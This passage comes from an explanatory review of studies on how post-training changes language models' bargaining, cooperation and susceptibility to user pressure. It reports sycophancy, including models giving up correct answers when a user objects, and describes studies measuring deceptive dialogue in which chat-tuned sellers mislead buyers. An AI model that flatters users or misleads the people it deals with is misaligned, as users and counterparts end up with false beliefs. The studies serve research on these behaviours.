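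To see how much of this shows up in reward scores, Itai Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest.

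So the second and third claims hold for a large minority of prompts, but on most prompts the same optimization made the model more truthful. Even if raters consistently prefer agreement, the reward may not favor it. Suppose raters choose the agreeable answer 60% of the time in each of nine comparisons and 1% of the time in a tenth, where agreeing would be disastrous. Most raters prefer agreement in nine of the ten comparisons, but the agreeable answers get a slightly lower average reward than the alternatives, because the reward gap in the tenth comparison is larger than the other nine combined.

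All of this concerns factual questions, and whether it carries over to bargaining depends partly on why raters like agreement. If they enjoy a supportive tone, they might also prefer a model that is accommodating toward an opponent. Or they may share the user's mistaken belief and pick the answer they think is right, which Itai Shapira and colleagues also consider possible. Rewarding that choice would not train a model to accept a bad price.

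A habit of yielding to the user could also carry over to the opponent, because negotiation software often presents the opponent's messages to the model as if a user had written them. The sample code that Albayaydh and Zhao published does this. Sycophancy could therefore plausibly lead to soft bargaining, but the sycophancy studies don't test whether it does.

### Sycophancy before preference optimization

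Most sycophancy may arise before preference optimization. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Their three benchmarks cover giving up correct answers under pressure, echoing the user's opinions, and flattering people who ask for advice. After supervised fine-tuning, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference optimization. That last stage raised the score in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

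Raters' preferences could still be indirectly responsible, because much of the fine-tuning data came from other companies' chat models, which had themselves been through preference optimization. Yang and colleagues say they can't trace this influence. In all three model families, they also found that a pattern of internal activity that accompanies sycophantic answers was stronger in the answers the preference data marked as better than in those it marked as worse. The preference data therefore does lean in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but the fine-tuning data contained 7 to 43 times as many examples.

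A second study, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), separates two behaviors that a single sycophancy score can combine. It gave multiple-choice questions to 13 base and post-trained models, mostly of 7 or 8 billion parameters. When the prompt included someone's claim about the answer, every base model already gave a professor's claim more weight than an unreliable stranger's. Post-training changed how strongly each source's claim affected the answers but mostly kept the sources in the same order.

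The result was different when the model had already answered and the user objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models mostly kept their correct answers. Every post-trained model gave them up more often than its base version, even when the two were equally sure at first. The released chat models abandoned more than half of their correct answers on the questions where they were least sure, and between 6% and 52%, depending on the model, on those where they were surest. This tendency was present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference optimization then reduced it in the Tülu 3 family and increased it in the OLMo 2 family.

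Post-trained models switched even more often when the objection named another answer. After the user replied "I think the answer is B", they abandoned 61–100% of their correct answers. Most switched nearly as readily when their confidence had been high as when it had been low. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, since a model that was weighing evidence would keep the answers it was most confident in. Qwen2.5 Instruct switched on only about a quarter of those answers, which suggests that assistant training doesn't inevitably produce the habit.

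A counteroffer resembles this kind of objection because the other side rejects the model's position and proposes another. The analogy is imperfect because repeating a wrong answer doesn't make it right, whereas a negotiator can learn something from a counteroffer about what the other side will accept, so moving toward it may be sensible.

The two studies disagree about base models. Yang and colleagues found that base models gave up correct answers under pressure more often than the fine-tuned versions did. In their test, users made four increasingly forceful objections, some with made-up reasons or citations, and another model judged the free-form replies. Yao and colleagues used a single bare objection and read the answer directly from the model's probabilities. A base model may well hold out against "Are you sure?" and still give in to a long, confident argument, because agreement often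 follows such arguments in text. In a negotiation, it would then resist plain pressure but concede to a persuasive story.

Research on the models' internal workings also suggests that "sycophancy" covers more than one thing. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that one set of attention heads (components that pass information between parts of the text) carried a user's stated opinion, while a different set responded to "Are you sure?" by suppressing the original answer. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) prompted Google's Gemma 2 to agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. With no such prompt, the model's internal activity was closest to the conflict-avoiding version. A conflict-avoiding bargainer might open ambitiously and then give in when the other side objects, so its opening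 offers would reveal little of the problem. But this result comes from one model, and similar internal activity doesn't show that the model had a motive.

### Planning, prompts and practice

A chat model could also concede too much for reasons other than agreeableness, the simplest being that it plans badly. If so, its base version should do no better, its mistakes should make it too stubborn at times and too soft at others, and stronger models or planning aids should help.

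Early results fit this well. Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations*, had chat models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 negotiate against copies of themselves. GPT-4 reached a matching agreement in only 28% of games and GPT-3.5 in 46%, even though they scored nothing without one. If the models were merely too eager to please, they should have agreed far more often. They did worst in games where both sides could have gained by cooperating, an opportunity that takes planning to discover.

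The softness may instead come from the prompt. A model that isn't told how hard to push has to guess what the user wants, and a fair compromise is a reasonable guess. If so, clearer instructions should fix most of the problem without further training. In one condition, Albayaydh and Zhao told agents to "negotiate a division you both find acceptable", which encourages an even split. The agents were dividing two goods, and each side valued a different one twice as much as the other. Splitting both goods evenly would produce 75% of the best possible joint value, and the agreements averaged 75% with one Llama model and 76% with another. When the agents had to follow a formal protocol with fixed types of message, the stronger model's average rose to 84%, while the weaker one's stayed at 76%. Joint value doesn't show which side conceded, but the result shows that an apparent preference for fairness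 can depend on the set-up.

The last rival explanation is lack of practice. A model may have been trained on a great deal of text about negotiation without ever having bargained and learned from the results. If so, the base model and the chat model should both bargain poorly, and practice with real payoffs should improve the chat model even if it remains a polite assistant.

Of the four explanations, only agreeableness predicts that a base model will bargain more firmly than its chat version. But assistant training also makes a model better at following rules and keeping track of a task, so a chat model could be softer than its base version and still earn more because it makes fewer mistakes. A fair test therefore has to measure refusals and concessions as well as payoffs.

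### Predicting 10,050 human decisions

Eilam Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a chat model from the same developer, which they call "aligned". The pairs came from 23 families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and ranged from about 100 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model read records of games that people had played and predicted what the person would do next; no model played a game itself.

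There were four kinds of game, each with several rounds:

- In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value with every round. The person accepts or rejects each proposal they receive.
- In negotiation, a buyer and a seller exchange prices for an item. The person can accept, reject, or leave and trade with someone else for no gain.
- In persuasion, a seller recommends products over 20 rounds and earns money from every sale, whatever the quality. The person decides whether to buy.
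- In the matrix games, two players choose between two actions for 10 rounds. One game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other. In the other, Battle of the Sexes, both want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

The prompt contained the rules, the history of the game and the start of a line recording the person's decision. Eilam Shapira and colleagues then read the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. If "accept" has a probability of 54% and "reject" 36%, with the remaining 10% on irrelevant words, the prediction is 54/(54 + 36), or a 60% chance of acceptance. Because the method needs no written reply, it works for a base model that might otherwise produce irrelevant text.

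For each game, they calculated the correlation between a model's predicted probabilities and the decisions people made, counting acceptance as 1 and refusal as 0. The model with the higher correlation won the comparison. They dropped a pair from a game if either model put less than 80% of its probability on the permitted words, or if both models' correlations were below 0.3. Of the 480 comparisons, 235 remained, and base models won 213 and chat models 22.

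| Game | Human decisions | All rounds (base–chat wins) | First round only | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 | 75–4 | 32–61 | 82–4 |
| Negotiation | 1,182 | 25–1 | 33–39 | 56–1 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 | 32–4 | 23–30 | 31–8 |
| Matrix games | 3,900 | 81–13 | – | – |

Base models also won by 380 to 100 with no filters, so dropping half of the comparisons doesn't explain the result. The difference in prompt format doesn't explain it either. Base models read plain text and chat models read their usual conversation format, but base models still won about five times as often when both read plain text, and also when both read the chat format. The 120 pairs aren't all independent tests, because 32 of them are versions of Qwen, but base models won most of the comparisons in each of the seven largest families.

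Some gaps were large. In bargaining, the predictions of the base version of Llama 3 70B had a correlation of 0.35 with people's decisions, while the chat version's had a correlation of −0.36. The chat version tended to assign a higher probability of acceptance to offers that people refused than to offers they accepted.

### First rounds, one-shot games and lotteries

Chat models won more comparisons than base models in the first round of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion, when there was no history to consider. Only the bargaining result is clearly more than chance. From the second round on, base models won far more.

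Eilam Shapira and colleagues also tested decisions that people make only once. In 2,416 single-round matrix games, chat models predicted people's choices better in 57 comparisons and base models did better in 14. In 1,001 choices between two lotteries, where there is no opponent, chat models did better by 62 to 28. The lottery result is firmer, because every correlation the paper lists for individual models in the matrix games is between −0.13 and 0.16, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that chat models predict people well there.

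The proposed explanation is that post-training moves models from a descriptive picture of people (what they do) toward a normative one (what they should do). Textbook advice matches what people do fairly well in a lottery or the opening round of a game, but later on people retaliate, hold grudges and reward good treatment. Raters may not approve of such behavior, in which case post-training would lower its probability, as in the formula above. The lottery result is also evidence against the idea that post-training simply damaged the models, since general damage would have made them worse at everything.

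"Normative" isn't the same as "agreeable", though. A textbook bargainer whose money loses value each round may accept a poor offer because waiting would cost more, while an annoyed person refuses it. A chat model could predict that the offer will be accepted either because it learned to be nice or because it learned some economics.

### Predicting a refusal and making one

Correlation also can't show which model is more inclined to accept. Suppose one model gives acceptance a 10% chance when people refused and a 20% chance when they accepted, while another gives 80% and 90%. Both correlate perfectly with people's decisions, although the second predicts acceptance far more strongly. If post-training had raised a model's predicted chance of acceptance by 20 percentage points in every case, its correlation wouldn't have changed. The chat models' lower correlations mean they were worse at predicting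 which offers people would accept, which could happen with or without a general shift toward acceptance.

The same problem affects the most striking prompt test. Eilam Shapira and colleagues repeated the bargaining and negotiation predictions with ten versions of the prompt, one of which gave the model a "selfish" persona that maximizes personal gain. Base models still won by 100 to 6, compared with 101 to 5 for the standard prompt and 98 to 4 for a persona that values fairness. Asking for selfishness did not restore the chat models' ability to predict people, but this doesn't show that they are unable to bargain selfishly when told to. People aren't purely selfish, so a chat model that obeyed the instruction perfectly might predict them badly for that reason.

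The people in these games were also playing against language models. In the bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games, they saw only a name such as Alice and didn't know their opponent was a model. In the matrix games, they knew their opponent might be artificial. Their decisions were responses to language models' offers and arguments, and they may respond differently to other people.

All 120 pairs were open-weight models, because the companies behind closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude don't release the base versions. In bargaining, the base models' median advantage in correlation grew with size, from 0.22 among models below 3 billion parameters to 0.36 among those with at least 14 billion. The advantage might therefore persist in the leading closed models, but only the companies that make them can check. Each pair compares a base model with a finished chat model, so the results can't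 separate the effects of preference optimization from those of supervised fine-tuning, which Yang and colleagues found to matter more for sycophancy.

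## Base and chat models playing the same games

Eilam Shapira and colleagues compared 120 pairs of models, but only on predicting what people would do. In two other studies, base models and their post-trained versions made the decisions themselves. One study used games in which players choose whether to cooperate, and the other used conversations in which a speaker could gain by misleading the listener. Neither measured how well a model haggles over a price, but both are relevant to whether assistant training makes models accommodating. In most of the games, the trained versions cooperated less than their base models, the opposite of what would be expected if training made them more accommodating.

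### Two hundred rounds against copies of itself

*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested seven families of open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. It used three released versions from each family: the base model, the model after SFT, and the model after a later stage of preference or reward optimization, which the paper calls "aligned". Two to five copies of the same version played one another for 200 rounds in each of seven games. The prompt told the models to aim for the most points in the long run and gave a 99% probability that another round would follow. For each move, the model wrote a rationale and then picked one of the permitted actions.

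In the donation game, three players start every round with 2 points. In one version, a player who donates gives up 0.6 points, and each of the other two receives 0.6. Whatever the others do, a player ends the round with 0.6 more points by not donating. But each player ends with 2.6 points if all three donate, and only 2 if nobody does. A lone donor ends with 1.4, and a player who keeps their points while the other two donate ends with 3.2. Because the game repeats, donating can still make sense if it keeps the others donating.

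When the players could see up to forty past rounds, base models donated about 54% of the time, SFT models 13–16% and aligned models 9–12%, depending on how much good a donation did. The SFT and aligned models also cooperated less on average than the base models in the other games with two possible actions. The table gives averages across the seven families.

| Game | What cooperating means | Base | SFT | Aligned |
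|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Paying into a pool that grows and is shared equally | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Shared resource | Taking less from a common stock | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Donation | Paying to benefit the other two players | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Volunteer | Paying for a benefit that everyone receives | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Assurance | Joining a project that needs enough members | 87% | 76% | 78% |

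A sixth game, about whether to trust others with an investment, had the same result. The gap was smallest in the assurance game, where even a selfish player does best by joining if enough others join.

The trained models' low cooperation reduced their scores. At the payoffs above, a group that donates 53% of the time averages 2.32 points per player per round, while one that donates 9% of the time averages 2.05. Liu and colleagues found that the trained models earned less on average than the base models in both the donation game and the public goods game, although the prompt told them to maximize their points.

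### Longer memories and withdrawn cooperation

The same models also played with only the last two rounds visible. Showing them forty rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points in SFT models and 11 points in aligned models. The drop was larger after chat training in six of the seven families, all except InternLM2. Most of the change had already appeared after SFT, and the further 3 points from the last training stage could be chance. Yang and colleagues also found that most of the change in sycophancy had appeared after SFT.

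An earlier experiment from much of the same team helps to explain the drop. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven post-trained models play repeated games and found that longer visible histories reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time with two rounds visible and 21% with eighty. The researchers then replaced most of the eighty real rounds with invented ones in which everyone cooperated. Cooperation largely recovered even though the prompt was as long as before, so the content of the history had caused the decline. A single betrayal stays visible for many rounds, the model responds by withholding cooperation, and its response becomes part of the record that the other players see.

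In the newer study, Liu and colleagues also gave SFT and aligned models saved records from public goods games and asked for one decision. When the prompt said more rounds were likely, seeing the record lowered contributions by 16 percentage points in SFT models and 22 in aligned ones. When the prompt said this was the last round, the record still lowered contributions by 16 and 12 points, although the results varied widely between model families. Past behavior doesn't affect which choice earns more in a last round, so the models may have been retaliating or simply continuing the pattern in the record.

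Either way, this behavior doesn't fit a model that has learned to please whoever it deals with, because such a model should keep giving after the other players stop.

### The Traveler's Dilemma

The seventh game, the Traveler's Dilemma, had the opposite result. In this game, two players each claim an amount. If the claims match, both receive that amount. Otherwise, both payments are based on the lower claim, with a bonus for the player who made it and an equal penalty for the other. Suppose the highest permitted claim is 9 and the bonus is 1.7. If both players claim 9, each receives 9, but a player who claims 8 against 9 receives 9.7 and leaves the other with 6.3. Players have the same incentive to undercut at every claim above the minimum of 2, and they end up at 2 if both keep following it, so high claims are the cooperative choice.

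On a scale from 0 for the lowest claim to 100 for the highest, base models averaged about 40, SFT models 67 and aligned models 62. Post-training made models more cooperative in this game, so the donation game results are not enough to conclude that it makes them selfish.

### Are base models nicer?

The donation game seems to suggest that base models are generous and that training makes them stingy. A rate near 54% is also roughly what a player would produce by picking one of two actions at random. The results for each family fit neither description well. These are the average cooperation rates with forty rounds visible, in percent:

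| Family (base / trained, where the names differ) | Donation: base | SFT | Aligned | Public goods: base | SFT | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 100 | 10 | 5 | 100 | 38 | 36 |
| DeepSeekMath | 96 | 9 | 4 | 99 | 36 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 / Tülu 3 | 89 | 14 | 6 | 98 | 38 | 30 |
| Mistral / Zephyr | 48 | 27 | 15 | 48 | 54 | 89 |
| InternLM2 | 42 | 31 | 35 | 37 | 39 | 46 |
| OLMo 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 7 | 13 |
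| Qwen3 / Nemotron-Cascade | 1 | 4 | 3 | 16 | 53 | 41 |

The base models' donation rates averaged 54% but varied widely. Three donated nearly always, two nearly never, and two somewhat less than half the time. In the public goods game, the aligned version contributed more than its base model in four of the seven families. The average still fell because the other three base models had contributed almost every time, which left room for decreases large enough to outweigh the four increases.

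The payoffs seem to have had little effect on those three models' choices. The base version of Llama 3.1 contributed in 98% of public goods rounds whether each point it paid in returned 0.8 points to it or only 0.4. The SFT version's rate fell from 51% to 26% as the return shrank. In the volunteer game, one volunteer is enough, and every extra one bears the cost without adding any benefit. The base model volunteered 97% of the time even when volunteering cost seven-eighths of what it gained.

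SmolLM2's base model chose the cooperative action at least 99% of the time in all five games in the first table, but its claims in the Traveler's Dilemma averaged 4 on the scale of 100, close to the minimum. A generous player wouldn't claim so little, so the model might simply be picking the first action listed. In their earlier experiment, Liu and colleagues gave the first label, A0, to contributing in the public goods game and a later label, A3, to the high claim in the Traveler's Dilemma. If the newer study kept that order, always choosing the first option would look cooperative in the public goods game and distrustful in the Traveler's Dilemma. Swapping the labels would show whether the model was doing this, but the newer paper reports no such test.

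Some evidence suggests that base models' play is not all noise. Liu and colleagues point out that the base versions of InternLM2 and Qwen3 cooperated 6 to 8 points less when they could see more history, so these models did use the record. OLMo 3's base model volunteered 83% of the time when volunteering meant a small loss and 30% when it meant a large one. The OLMo 3 and Qwen3 base models, the two newest in the study, almost never donated but nearly always joined the assurance project. A selfish player with some grasp of the rules would do roughly the same, so "nicer before training" is the wrong description of these two models.

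Another test gave all three versions the same made-up histories and changed only what the prompt said about the future. In the shared-resource game, base models held back 6 percentage points more often when told to expect more rounds than when told the round was the last. The difference was 14 points for SFT models and 25 for aligned models. Together with the Llama figures, this suggests that training made many of the models more responsive to rules and circumstances, and that responsive players withhold more often in games where withholding brings an immediate benefit.

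The choice of version also matters. Nvidia released several intermediate versions of Nemotron-Cascade, which it built on Qwen3. Across the six two-action games, the base model cooperated 54% of the time, the SFT version 46% and the RLHF version 39%. The next training stage, which rewards following explicit instructions, raised the rate to 56%, and the final release cooperated 54% of the time. *CoopShift* counts the RLHF version as this family's aligned model. If it had used the final release, the family's average cooperation rate would have been practically the same as the base model's, although the final release still lost more cooperation than the base model as the visible history grew.

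### Misleading the other side

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 in conversation. In its house-showing task, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to visit a house. Only the seller knows all five facts that matter, such as whether the house is big and whether the neighborhood is quiet.

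Their measure, belief misalignment, is how far the conversation moves the listener's beliefs from the truth:

(distance from the truth at the end − distance at the start) / number of messages from the speaker

Distance is the number of facts the listener has wrong. A language model estimates the listener's beliefs from the conversation. If a buyer starts with one wrong belief and has three wrong beliefs after the seller's fourth message, the score is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. A seller who corrects the buyer's mistakes gets a negative score. Abdulhai and colleagues then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

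Belief misalignment is a broader measure of deception than the count of false statements that Zhu and colleagues used. A seller who answers a question about noise by praising the local bakery has said nothing false, but the score rises if the buyer wrongly concludes that the street is quiet. When 20 people rated 60 of the conversations for deceptiveness, their ratings correlated more strongly with belief misalignment (0.79) than with a count of deceptive messages (0.67).

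With no instruction to deceive, the models scored as follows:

| Task | 8B base | 8B chat | 70B base | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House showing | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Bargaining over items | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Charity appeal | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

Only the house-showing scores rose with post-training, more than tripling in the 70B model. The nutritionists and charity workers misled their listeners less after training. Abdulhai and colleagues write that chat models "often become more deceptive" in strategic tasks, and name item bargaining along with house showing, but the item-bargaining score halved in the smaller model and stayed the same in the larger one. Elsewhere they give the 70B chat model's house-showing score as 0.52, but the 235% increase they report fits only the 0.67 in the table.

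The bargaining task is the closest of the four to an ordinary negotiation. Two agents divide some books, hats and balls, each item has a private point value for each agent, and neither gets anything without a deal. The deception scores for this task seem unreliable. Telling the 8B chat model to be honest raised its score from 0.16 to 0.44, almost as high as the 0.47 it reached when told to lie. Either the honesty instruction backfired, which Abdulhai and colleagues suspect, or the score reflects something other than deception.

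The rescaling also makes the house-showing scores hard to interpret. Scores in that task originally ran from roughly −1 to 0.5. If the rescaling was linear over that range, a score of 0.67 means the buyer's beliefs were about as accurate at the end as at the start, and 0.20 means the seller left the buyer much better informed. The 70B chat model would still be the less helpful source of information, but "deceptive" might be too strong for its average conversation.

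The smaller chat model also gained little by misleading the buyer more than the base model did. In a separate comparison on the house-showing task, the 8B base and chat models earned nearly the same task reward, 0.52 and 0.53.

### Models trained to reason

A model can learn to write out long reasoning before it responds when its post-training includes problems with checkable answers. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models from the same companies. Each model made 100 separate decisions per game. In the dictator game, a player decides how much of its money to give away.

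| Model | Average gift in the dictator game | Cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperated in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100% | 99% |
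| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 32% | 96% | 93% |

The reasoning version gave less and cooperated less in every pair, but the size of the difference varied widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated nearly as often with extended thinking on, while Gemini went from almost always cooperating to almost never. A chat model can also be uncooperative without reasoning, as DeepSeek-V3 was when it betrayed its partner in 97 of 100 Prisoner's Dilemmas.

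The extra training may not be the cause. When Li and Shirado prompted GPT-4o, without further training, to work through 15 steps of written reasoning before choosing, its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33%. In *The Memory Curse*, removing the written reasoning often reduced the loss of cooperation over long histories.

Selfish players did well only when grouped with generous ones. In mixed groups playing ten rounds, o1 earned more points than the GPT-4o players. But all-GPT-4o groups averaged 3,932 points, compared with 740 for all-o1 groups, because the o1 players rarely contributed to the shared pool that would have increased everyone's points.

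A second comparison also found that reasoning models generally gave less than ordinary chat models, but the pattern was less consistent. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game in which they could join a group that allowed rewards and punishments. Average contributions ranged from 13.7 to 18.7 of 20 tokens per round for the four ordinary chat models, and from 5.4 to 12.6 for the reasoning models. OpenAI's o3-mini contributed 9.3 tokens at its low reasoning setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, so more reasoning didn't always mean less giving, although the high setting had only one run. DeepSeek-V3 contributed 14.3 tokens after cooperating very little in Li and Shirado's study, so a model's generosity evidently depends a good deal on how the game is set up and described.

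All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may behave differently. The results still show that different kinds of post-training can have different effects. *CoopShift* includes an example in DeepSeekMath, whose public goods contributions fell from 36% to 4%. Its last training stage was reinforcement learning on mathematics, with no raters preferring agreeable answers.

### Withholding points and holding a price

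Choosing not to donate is different from bargaining firmly. A firm negotiator wants an agreement and tries to improve its terms, usually by convincing the other side that worse offers will be refused. The donation game has no offers, no reservation prices and nothing to agree on, and a player who withholds makes no demand of the others.

In Li and Shirado's results, readiness to betray a partner did not always come with firmness. They also tested the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. The lowest share a responder will accept is a simple measure of firmness. o1 betrayed its partner in 84 of 100 Prisoner's Dilemmas, yet the lowest share it would accept averaged about 7%, slightly below GPT-4o's 10%, though that difference could be chance. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but its minimum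 was 22%. Betraying a partner and accepting a small share are both selfish in a sense, since a small share is worth more than nothing, but a buyer could easily push a seller with o1's threshold into accepting a low price.

The cooperation games provide some evidence about exploitability. A model that donates in every round, like SmolLM2's base version, would do badly against a partner that never donates. But *CoopShift* matched each model only with copies of itself, so it never tested that base model against such a partner.

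### Obstacles to a fair comparison

Self-play also makes the versions harder to compare, because replacing a base model with its aligned version changes the player, its partners and the history they produce together. If the aligned group cooperates less, its members may be less willing to give, or they may be slower to forgive one early lapse. Testing both versions against the same fixed opponent would separate these explanations. The made-up histories partly do this, but they only cover single decisions.

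Prompt format is another difficulty in comparing base and chat models. Eilam Shapira and colleagues could rule out its effect on predictions by running both models in both formats, but in a long negotiation, a model that misreads the format has many more chances to make mistakes.

A base model may also fall out of its role. It can write the buyer's reply as well as its own, drift into a different story or repeat itself. In *CoopShift*, every rationale ended in a permitted action, so a base model that had lost track of the game would still be recorded as either cooperating or not. In open conversation, a confused seller might look honest because it never made a persuasive pitch. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the 70B base model's low house-showing score. But confusion could equally misinform a listener, and the same model had the highest score of the four Llama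 models in the nutrition task.

The models' size and age also limit these findings. No model in *CoopShift* had more than 8 billion parameters, and Abdulhai and colleagues' larger Llama is from 2024. Neither study provides much evidence about the models that companies would trust with a real negotiation today.

There appears to be no published comparison of a base model and its chat version haggling over a price in free conversation. Researchers have tended to exclude base models from the start. *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback* (2023), an early study of price haggling, required every model to be at least a chatbot. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) compares a "base model" with a trained one in sales based on Craigslist listings, but it uses the term only to mean the model before its negotiation training.

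Researchers could run such a study by starting each negotiation with a short transcript of earlier haggling, so that the base model has a dialogue to continue. Both versions would then bargain against a program with a hidden reservation price, like the one Zhang and colleagues built. The researchers would need to count separately the negotiations in which a model lost track of the negotiation.

The base model's average firmness would mostly reflect which transcripts the researchers chose. A more informative measure would be how much each version's firmness changes between transcripts with a timid seller and transcripts with a stubborn one. If the base model adapted to each seller but the chat model stayed soft after both, the chat model would have lost some of the base model's ability to vary its firmness.

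## What changes when a model is told to be tough

The simplest way to make a chat model bargain harder is to tell it to. An instruction such as "negotiate hard" can change an agent's tone, opening offer, concessions and final price, but a change in one doesn't guarantee a change in the next. An agent may sound tougher and still agree to the same price it would have without the instruction.

### Aggressive instructions in an office marketplace

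In December 2025, 69 employees of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, let Claude agents buy and sell belongings for them. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers became the agent's instructions, and each employee got a $100 budget. The agents then posted listings and haggled with one another in the company's chat software, and no human stepped in.

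Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and employees exchanged the goods after its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The four markets produced 782 sales in total, at an average price of about $20.

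Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark which participants had asked for aggressive negotiating, then compared their results with everyone else's. One participant told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first" when buying, while another wanted "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler".

Aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more. But these sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, and after Anthropic adjusted for that, the difference fell to about $1, which could easily be chance. Their likelihood of selling an item differed from other sellers' by about 5 percentage points, which could also be chance. If anything, aggressive buyers paid slightly more than other buyers.

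The model made a clearer difference. The ranges in this table are approximate and follow from Anthropic's estimates and p-values.

| Comparison | Change in price | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Seller asked for aggression, asking price accounted for | +$0.95 | −$0.80 to +$2.70 |
| Buyer asked for aggression | +$0.56 | −$3.30 to +$4.50 |
| Opus instead of Haiku as the seller's agent | +$2.68 | +$0.30 to +$5.10 |
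| Opus instead of Haiku as the buyer's agent | −$2.45 | −$4.40 to −$0.50 |

The ranges for aggression are wide, so the data rule out a large effect but not a modest one. An aggressive instruction could have saved buyers as much as a better model did, and this experiment would probably have missed it. Some caution is also warranted for the first row, because Anthropic's footnote describes the outcome as the share of the gap between asking price and minimum price that the agent captured, rather than a dollar amount.

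Anthropic randomly assigned the models in the mixed markets and could compare prices for the same item. But participants chose their own instructions, so those who asked for aggression may have owned different things or valued them more. The extra $26 in their asking prices could reflect better goods or greater ambition. If it reflects ambition, adjusting for asking price removes part of the effect of toughness, since opening high is one way to be tough. The adjusted figure would then show only whether requesting aggression made a difference at a given asking price.

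Claude was also on both sides of every sale, and the owners were colleagues. A different opponent might have conceded more readily or walked out.

The agents could follow instructions about style. A participant named Rowan asked for "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck", and the agent played the part with enthusiasm. It was looking for a bicycle and announced that it had up to $100 to spend. A seller asked $75 for a folding bike, the cowboy offered $55, the seller suggested $65, and the cowboy accepted. Despite the distinctive tone, the agent had revealed its budget and accepted the midpoint between the two opening prices. In another run, when Haiku represented the same seller, the same buyer got the bike for $38.

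### The MIT-led competition

The competition that produced "Therapist 2.0" offers far more data. It took place in February 2025, according to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, and drew 278 participants. They entered 254 agents in a preliminary round about the price of a used table, and 197 in a final round with three exercises: the price of a chair, a job contract and a rental contract. Vaccaro and colleagues matched every agent with every other agent in its round, for a total of 180,098 negotiations.

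GPT-4.5 scored each entrant's prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and separately for dominance. Dominance meant acting firmly or forcefully for one's own interests, for example by setting an anchor or using one's best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA). A prompt could therefore score high on dominance by giving advice about counteroffers, without any harsh language. One of the researchers scored a fifth of the prompts by hand and mostly agreed with GPT-4.5.

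This table gives the estimated difference in an agent's earnings when its score is 50 points higher. A dagger marks statistically significant differences. An agent that made no deal got nothing in the two price exercises and 500 points in the two contract exercises.

| Exercise (average earnings) | Dominance, all negotiations | Dominance, deals only | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, deals only |
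|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table ($37) | −$1 | +$0.50 | +$6† | −$6† |
| Chair ($28) | +$3† | +$4† | +$3† | −$1 |
| Job contract (1,634 points) | +26 | +28† | +112† | −33† |
| Rental contract (1,900 points) | −17 | +10 | +226† | −90† |

Warm agents reached deals more often in all four exercises, and this outweighed their worse terms. Dominance was not significantly linked to the deal rate in any exercise. It improved agents' terms in completed deals for the chair and the job contract, but not detectably for the table or the rental, so the general finding that dominant agents claim more rests on only two exercises.

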